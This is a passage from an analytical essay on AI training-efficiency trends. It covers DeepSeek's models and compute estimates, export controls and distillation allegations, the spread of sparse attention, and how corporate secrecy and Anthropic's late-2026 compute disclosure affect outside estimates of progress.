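This calculation treats the two models as equally capable, but DeepSeek's tests put V3 close to GPT-4o, which scores about 3 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a rough conversion in which ten times the compute adds about 9 points, so a 3-point difference corresponds to about 2.2 times the compute. Applying this factor raises V3's yearly gain to a little over fourfold. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the adjustment could be much larger or disappear.

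Amodei reached a similar conclusion from costs, calling DeepSeek "on-trend at best". He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year, so a model that matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o about a year later should cost a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be behind those models by a factor of about two in compute, so on this trend it should cost about an eighth as much. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the figure was $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much, which is a smaller saving than the trend predicts. Amodei runs a competing company and wrote the essay to defend export controls, so he had reasons to play down V3, but the comparison with GPT-4 leads to much the same conclusion.

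The argument for faster progress relies on comparisons with newer models. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and speculates that OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10²⁵, ten times as much. R1 came out about four months after the first version of o1, but a tenfold saving would take 20 months if efficiency improved fourfold a year. Epoch AI's figure for o1 assumes that nearly all of the compute went into training GPT-4o. If that is right, V3 came close to GPT-4o's performance seven months later with a twelfth of the compute, which implies that efficiency improved at a rate of about 70-fold a year.

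That rate is unreliable because it rests on a guessed compute figure and a very short interval, and it measures catch-up progress in any case. The longer comparison with GPT-4 is better evidence, although it too depends on an estimate. That comparison does not make DeepSeek's methods less original. Amodei credited the company with real innovations in the key-value cache and in mixture of experts, and innovations like these make up a trend of three- or fourfold a year. He was less impressed by R1, which he thought essentially replicated o1. However, OpenAI had not published its training method, and DeepSeek published one that others could use.

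### Did a shortage of chips force the savings?

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. For the Chinese market, Nvidia made the H800, which has slower links between chips than the H100. DeepSeek designed parts of V3 to cope with slow links. Data moved only about a third as fast between machines as within them, so DeepSeek had the router send each token to at most four machines. Any company that spreads experts over many machines faces this problem, but slower hardware makes it more pressing.

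Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, thinks the compute shortage mattered most. Chinese developers found more efficient forms of attention "because they had less compute to work with", he told Osmonbekov (2026) in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, an article in Fortune. He thinks American companies at first just used more compute with an inefficient technique.

Amodei disagrees that export controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations because, if reports were right, its 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. His argument is stronger for V3 than for the later models, because the gap was larger by 2025. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute that year as two of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined.

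A shortage of compute can also hold back research, because it limits how many experiments a company can run. Richer companies can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute. Epoch AI therefore doubts that companies short of compute find new methods faster, though it suggests they may take more risks on methods that could save a lot of compute, since a failed run costs them much less than it costs a company with huge training runs.

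The shortage probably influenced what DeepSeek worked on more than how fast it made discoveries. But it is hard to show that the shortage influenced even its choice to work on sparse attention. DeepSeek said it did so because full attention made long texts too expensive, both for users and in post-training, and every developer of reasoning models has this problem.

### Did DeepSeek learn from American models?

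American companies and agencies have accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of American models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect model outputs. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Just Security, a law and security policy publication, concluded from these disclosures that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". In April, the US government made a similar accusation, which Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

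In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further. In a joint cybersecurity advisory, they named DeepSeek and five other companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. They said DeepSeek had run organised campaigns since at least 2024 to train V3 and R1. According to Osmonbekov, they also claimed that this let DeepSeek understate its training cost as $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

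DeepSeek says V3's pretraining text came only from ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. It denies deliberately adding such text in the final phase of pretraining.

The amounts of text suggest that distillation could have mattered mainly in post-training. The agencies say all six companies together took billions of tokens, while V3 alone trained on 14.8 trillion. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, but even that would be less than 1% of V3's training text. Post-training needs much less data. For example, DeepSeek used 4 billion tokens to distil R1. Copied answers could therefore have improved V3's and R1's benchmark scores considerably while making up a negligible share of the training text.

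If so, V3 would look more efficient than its methods are, because its 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP exclude the compute behind the American models. But distillation can't account for compressed attention, small experts or 8-bit training, which are part of how DeepSeek built and ran the network. Distillation also doesn't fully explain R1. OpenAI showed users only o1's final answers, not its full reasoning, although the agencies allege that Chinese companies found ways to extract hidden reasoning from American models. R1-Zero learned by attempting problems and having its answers checked, which doesn't require a teacher model.

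### How rivalry and open publication spread the methods

Rivalry is hard to separate from the other two causes. Export controls result from rivalry between states, and a company has more reason to copy a model if it competes with the model's owner. The clearest direct evidence of rivalry is in DeepSeek's own reports. *DeepSeek-V3.2* notes that the gap between open and closed models appears to be widening, lists three weaknesses of open models, and presents its new methods as remedies.

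Rivalry also affects what companies publish. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, and after R1's success several other Chinese companies released open models too. Baidu, which had kept its models closed, cited DeepSeek as a reason for opening them. Other developers can then build on the published work. *Assembly of Experts*, for instance, used DeepSeek's open models to assemble new variants called Chimera.

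Sparse attention shows how quickly a published method can spread. Ding (2026), in *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs*, lists the first models from each company to use it:

| Company | First model with sparse attention | Date |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3.2-Exp | September 2025 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 |
| Tencent | Hy4 Preview | August 2026 |
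| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 |

MiniMax also adopted the idea in its M3 model. Z.ai used DeepSeek's version, while Alibaba and MiniMax developed their own. None of these companies had to discover for themselves that the idea worked in a large model. DeepSeek has also benefited from open research. It trained V4 with Muon, which came out of the NanoGPT speedrun.

Ding suspects this shared choice has become a disadvantage. He studied a task in which a model must combine information from a whole text to work out an address, then look up the entry there. Two layers of full attention can do this perfectly. Ding proved that sparse attention with a small, fixed number of layers does barely better than guessing if it selects too few tokens.

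The proof does not show that current models fail at this task. Ding also proved that sparse attention can solve it when k^(L−1) is at least N, where k is the number of tokens selected, L the number of layers and N the number of entries. With k at 2,048, three layers are enough for about 4 million entries, and large models have dozens of layers. Training might still fail to find the solution, which the proof doesn't address. The timing also counts against Ding's suspicion, because DeepSeek described the widening gap in December 2025, before the other companies in the table had adopted sparse attention.

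### Where Chinese models stood in late 2026

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind in reasoning. Epoch AI found that open models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, lagged by an average of four months in early 2026. Ding puts the lag at about six months by late 2026 for open models with sparse attention.

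Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先* (2026) that no Chinese model was in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index in December. The best, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47 points, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the previous version of the index, so part of the drop comes from a change in the test. The new version includes more software engineering, scientific research and unpublished questions. Qi thinks it may have exposed a gap that older benchmarks missed.

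SemiAnalysis expects such gaps to open and close in cycles, as a leading company makes an advance and others work out how to repeat it. Qi is less sure that the pattern will continue. American companies have begun to block distillation, and they increasingly use their own best models for research.

Chinese models have done better on price. In July, they held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market, because most Claude users probably access it elsewhere. Larridin, a firm that measures companies' use of AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models did reasonably well on about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks, at a fifth of the cost of American models. But by December, some OpenAI and Google models were also competitive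 on cost, according to Qi.

Published methods make it hard for a company to keep an advantage in efficiency. If DeepSeek's methods save its American rivals as much compute as they save DeepSeek, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. Epoch AI argues that only distillation clearly helps followers more than leaders, and guesses that distillation narrows the gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

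## Did secrecy and duplicated work slow progress, or only hide it?

AI companies published far less about their methods after ChatGPT made them commercial rivals. Outsiders lost data they need to measure efficiency, and a December 2026 disclosure by Anthropic suggests they have been underestimating it. There is less evidence that secrecy slowed the search for better methods. OpenAI did not publish how it trained its first reasoning models, yet at least four rivals matched the earliest one within eight months.

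### What companies stopped publishing

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 lists the model's 175 billion parameters, its 300 billion tokens of training text and their sources, the number of layers, the learning rate, and the training compute (3.14 × 10²³ FLOP). Readers can check the compute figure with the 6ND rule. The paper also describes seven smaller models, so readers can see how performance changed with size.

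OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains none of these figures. OpenAI cited the "competitive landscape" and safety as its reasons. The report does plot loss against training compute, to show that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller models. But it gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's total, so outsiders could see the shape of the curve but not how much compute any of the models used.

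Google began sharing less at about the same time. Its April 2022 paper on PaLM gave the model's size and the amount of training text, but its May 2023 report on PaLM 2 omitted the size and design. The Washington Post reported that month that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff in February that Google would share papers only after turning the work into products. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was waiting six months to release generative AI papers it considered strategic.

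The timing and the companies' own explanations suggest that competition was a major cause of the secrecy. Safety concerns predate that competition. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, but its paper still described the model and how OpenAI had collected the training text.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 2025 edition added new questions and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Training data and training compute were among the least disclosed subjects, and both are needed to estimate efficiency. Developers of open models scored above average. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored in the middle.

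### How soon did rivals match o1?

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and announced that the model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but did not publish the method. The table uses Epoch AI's scores and release dates to show when four rivals first passed o1-preview's score of 135.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Company | First model to pass o1-preview | Release date | Score | Months after o1-preview |
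|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.3 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 21 January 2025 | 135.9 | 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 141.6 | 5½ |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 29 April 2025 | 139.3 | 7½ |

The scores are uncertain by several points, so the order of the first two means little. The delays also include work the companies would have needed to do even if OpenAI had published everything, such as collecting problems and running the training. So secrecy after the release probably delayed each of these rivals by only part of the four to eight months.

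But counting from o1's release may understate the delay. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had an internal project called Q* on mathematical reasoning, and later reported that the project had become Strawberry, which led to o1. If OpenAI already knew in November 2023 that the approach worked, rivals were about 14 months behind when DeepSeek released R1. For the first ten of those months, they had no released product from which to infer what to try.

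DeepSeek and its Chinese rival Moonshot AI announced their reasoning models, R1 and Kimi k1.5, on the same day. Both companies reported good results from a simple form of reinforcement learning, without a search through possible solutions or a second model to grade each step. DeepSeek also described its failed attempts at those two more complicated approaches in the R1 paper. Companies rarely publish such failures, so rivals may each spend money on the same failed approach.

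Cases like this one are a biased sample, because outsiders can measure how long a secret lasted only after someone else has found the method or the company has revealed it. The sample would not include a method that one company discovered in 2023 and still keeps to itself, and secrecy slows rivals most in such cases.

### What duplicated research costs

In a simple model, five companies search independently for the same improvement. Each has the same constant chance of finding it per month, and would take two years on average. The first success then comes after an average of 2/5 of a year, or about five months. Keeping the method secret afterwards doesn't change that date.

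Secrecy matters for the next improvement if it builds on the first. If the first company publishes, all five can start on the next step at once. Otherwise only the companies that have found the first step can start. For two steps, the average time until some company has found both on its own is

T = 2 ∫₀^∞ [e^(−u)(1 + u)]⁵ du ≈ 1.4 years

The expression in square brackets is the chance that one company has not yet finished both steps, and the fifth power makes it the chance that none of the five has. The variable u is time in units of two years. The same method gives the figures for three steps:

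| Steps that build on one another | One company alone | Five companies that publish | Five companies that keep everything secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 0.4 years | 0.4 years |
| 2 | 4.0 years | 0.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 3 | 6.0 years | 1.2 years | 2.6 years |

Five secretive companies still make much faster progress than one company alone, even though they waste much of their effort. On average, the five put two company-years of work into a step before the first of them succeeds. If the other four then have to find it for themselves, they put in another eight company-years, so four-fifths of the total effort goes into repeating a discovery. In the standard model of how research produces ideas, this repetition lowers λ, the exponent that relates research effort to the pace of progress.

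Leaks reduce the delay. If every discovery reaches the other companies within four months, two steps take at most about 1.1 years on average, even if the company that made the first discovery does nothing in the meantime. That is at most about four months longer than with full publication, compared with about seven months longer without leaks.

The comparison is too favourable to publication because it assumes that companies would work equally hard whether or not they had to share their methods. A company that has to share a method at once gains less from finding it and may spend less on research. AI companies spend billions on experiments, and some of that spending depends on the hope of keeping the results private for a while.

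Evidence from other fields is mixed. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) examines more than 11,000 US patent applications that the government kept secret during the Second World War, and finds that secrecy held back later inventions that would have built on them. *Open disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) reports on a programming contest to solve a computational biology problem. Programmers who could see one another's work during the contest improved existing approaches efficiently but tried a narrower range of approaches.

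The second result is a reason not to count all parallel work as waste. Alibaba and MiniMax developed their own forms of sparse attention after DeepSeek published one, and comparing several designs may show which works best. The model above leaves out this benefit because every company in it looks for the same thing and a second discovery has no value.

### How well do companies keep secrets?

Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, listed first on OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, left to help found Anthropic. In 2025, Meta hired several researchers who had worked on o1 and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its new AI lab. California, where most of the leading American companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Britain enforces some, and Business Insider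 reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them to keep departing staff from joining rivals for up to a year.

Open models also spread methods, but only partly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. Outsiders can download these models and study their design, but they can't repeat the training. If Anson Ho is right that most efficiency gains come from better data, open developers are withholding the most important part of their methods.

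Even so, the best open models trail closed ones by only about 4.4 months, according to Mozilla's calculation from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. But a developer can distil a closed model's abilities from its answers without learning how its owner trained it, so the training methods may have stayed secret for longer than that.

The leading companies have also had trouble staying ahead of one another. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release, while the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. The shorter leads might suggest that secrecy did not become a stronger barrier after 2023. But rivals also had far more money and chips by late 2024 than when GPT-4 came out, so they could have caught up faster despite greater secrecy.

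The companies behave as if secrecy works. Anthropic cited the risk of helping other developers when it redacted METR's assessment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that publishing the company's loss figures "took some consideration" because they show competitors where OpenAI stands. This is some evidence that secrecy works, since the companies know what the secrets are, but a company gains little by publishing and so will also withhold information that might help a rival only slightly.

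The delay for any one important method is therefore probably months rather than years, at least for methods whose results customers can see. Improvements in data and pretraining are harder to notice from outside, and no comparable timeline exists for them.

### What McCandlish disclosed

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on 4 December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. Most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, counting both pretraining and post-training, and some took far less, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These included models that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing this put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, and attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

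Outsiders can infer very little about the compute used in a single training run from Anthropic's total spending, and can easily overestimate it. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to You. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its rated speed. At 40% of that speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost around $140 million, or less than 2% of the third-quarter total. Most of the rest could go to experiments, unreleased models or serving customers.

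Suppose outsiders think that a model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and estimate that older methods would have needed 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. They would calculate a threefold gain in efficiency. If the training run actually took 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain was ninefold, three times their estimate.

The effect on the yearly rate depends on whether outsiders made the same mistake about older models. In the next table, the true gain is ninefold over two years, or threefold a year, and outsiders overestimate the compute of some runs by a factor of three:

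| Runs that outsiders overestimate | Calculated gain over two years | Calculated yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Only the newer model | 3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Only the older model | 27-fold | 5.2-fold |
| Both models | 9-fold | 3.0-fold |

McCandlish's statement concerns models released in 2026. If the estimates for earlier models were about right, it fits the second row, and progress has been faster than outsiders thought. If outsiders had overestimated Claude's compute by the same factor for years, efficiency would be higher than they thought but would not have grown faster. Anthropic hasn't published the older figures that would show which is true.

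### How far does the correction reach?

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the compute used in AI training, points out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He thinks the statement allows for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, having used more, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. Several smaller Opus models, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8, would then be below the limit. He considers 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the first version of Fable 5. If he is right, outsiders may have been roughly correct about the frontier model but wrong about the cheaper ones.

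Nesov's own earlier estimate shows how weakly public evidence constrains these figures. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, partly by working back from the price of using them. To fit the new limit, he had to change several assumptions together:

| Assumption about the Opus 4 models | Before the disclosure | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
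| Share of the chips' capacity in use | 0.6 to 0.7 | about 0.4 |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Computing capacity used for training | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |

Both sets of assumptions had seemed compatible with Anthropic's prices. The number format complicates this further because chips do 8-bit operations faster, so a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP means different amounts of chip time depending on which kind of operation Anthropic counted.

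Distillation could make the correction too large. Nesov thinks Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos model. If so, the training compute for Opus 4.8 leaves out the compute used to train Mythos, and Anthropic's methods look more efficient than they are. Mythos would be a better test because it was Anthropic's largest model, but McCandlish gave no figure for it.

Other outside estimates are weaker still. Epoch AI's data on open and closed models put the training compute of GLM-4, a 2024 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Z.ai had said it trained its GLM-4 models on ten trillion tokens, but Epoch AI found no official parameter count and used a figure of 200 billion that someone else had suggested, "though no source provided". If the model had 100 billion parameters, the estimate is double what it should be. Such errors go in both directions and partly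 cancel in a large dataset, but not in an analysis like Scher's, which picks out the lowest figures.

Rival companies face the same uncertainty. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its peers do, but admits that the company can't see their figures. The belief is convenient for Anthropic, and its critics can't check it either.

### What published models can't show

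Secrecy also limits which models researchers can study. Ho and colleagues, for example, had to leave out any model whose developer kept its size or amount of training text secret. Experiments that compare old and new methods can test only published methods. As companies disclose less, both kinds of study increasingly measure progress in open research rather than at the frontier.

Published and frontier efficiency would grow at the same rate if secret methods always stayed ahead by the same factor. Suppose instead that published methods improve threefold a year for three years, while the leading companies go from having no lead to being twice as efficient as anyone using published methods. Efficiency then rises 27-fold in published models but 54-fold at the frontier, or about 3.8-fold a year. If the lead shrinks because methods leak or open developers catch up, progress measured from published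 models will overstate progress at the frontier.

A dataset of published models can also date progress too late. If a company discovers a method in 2023 and others publish it in 2025, the gain appears in 2025. When several secret methods become public within a few months, for example because DeepSeek publishes a detailed report, progress made over several years looks like a sudden burst. This affects any comparison of progress before and after ChatGPT, because companies changed how much they published at almost the same time. An apparent slowdown after 2022 could partly reflect a fall in publication, and a later speed-up could partly reflect other developers catching up.

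### What the disclosures of late 2026 leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic have now published pretraining losses for a series of models, but not the compute used to train each one. The GPT-4 report plotted loss against compute without giving the actual amounts, and OpenAI's newer figures plot loss against release date instead. McCandlish's limit doesn't supply the missing compute figures for Anthropic, because he did not say which models fall below it or by how much. Anthropic also hasn't published which new algorithms each Claude model uses or how much each algorithm contributes, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

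Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this as one of three measures, along with how much research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data. If other companies reported the same division every year, researchers could estimate how much compute goes into looking for better methods. They would still need to know how much of that work repeats what a rival has already done, which a company can't report without knowing its rivals' unpublished results.

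More complete data might still leave room for disagreement. METR, whose assessment covered only Anthropic, saw the evidence that the company redacted. It reports that much of this evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations" and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it. An outside evaluator with access to several companies could at least compare their methods and see how often they had made the same discovery independently.
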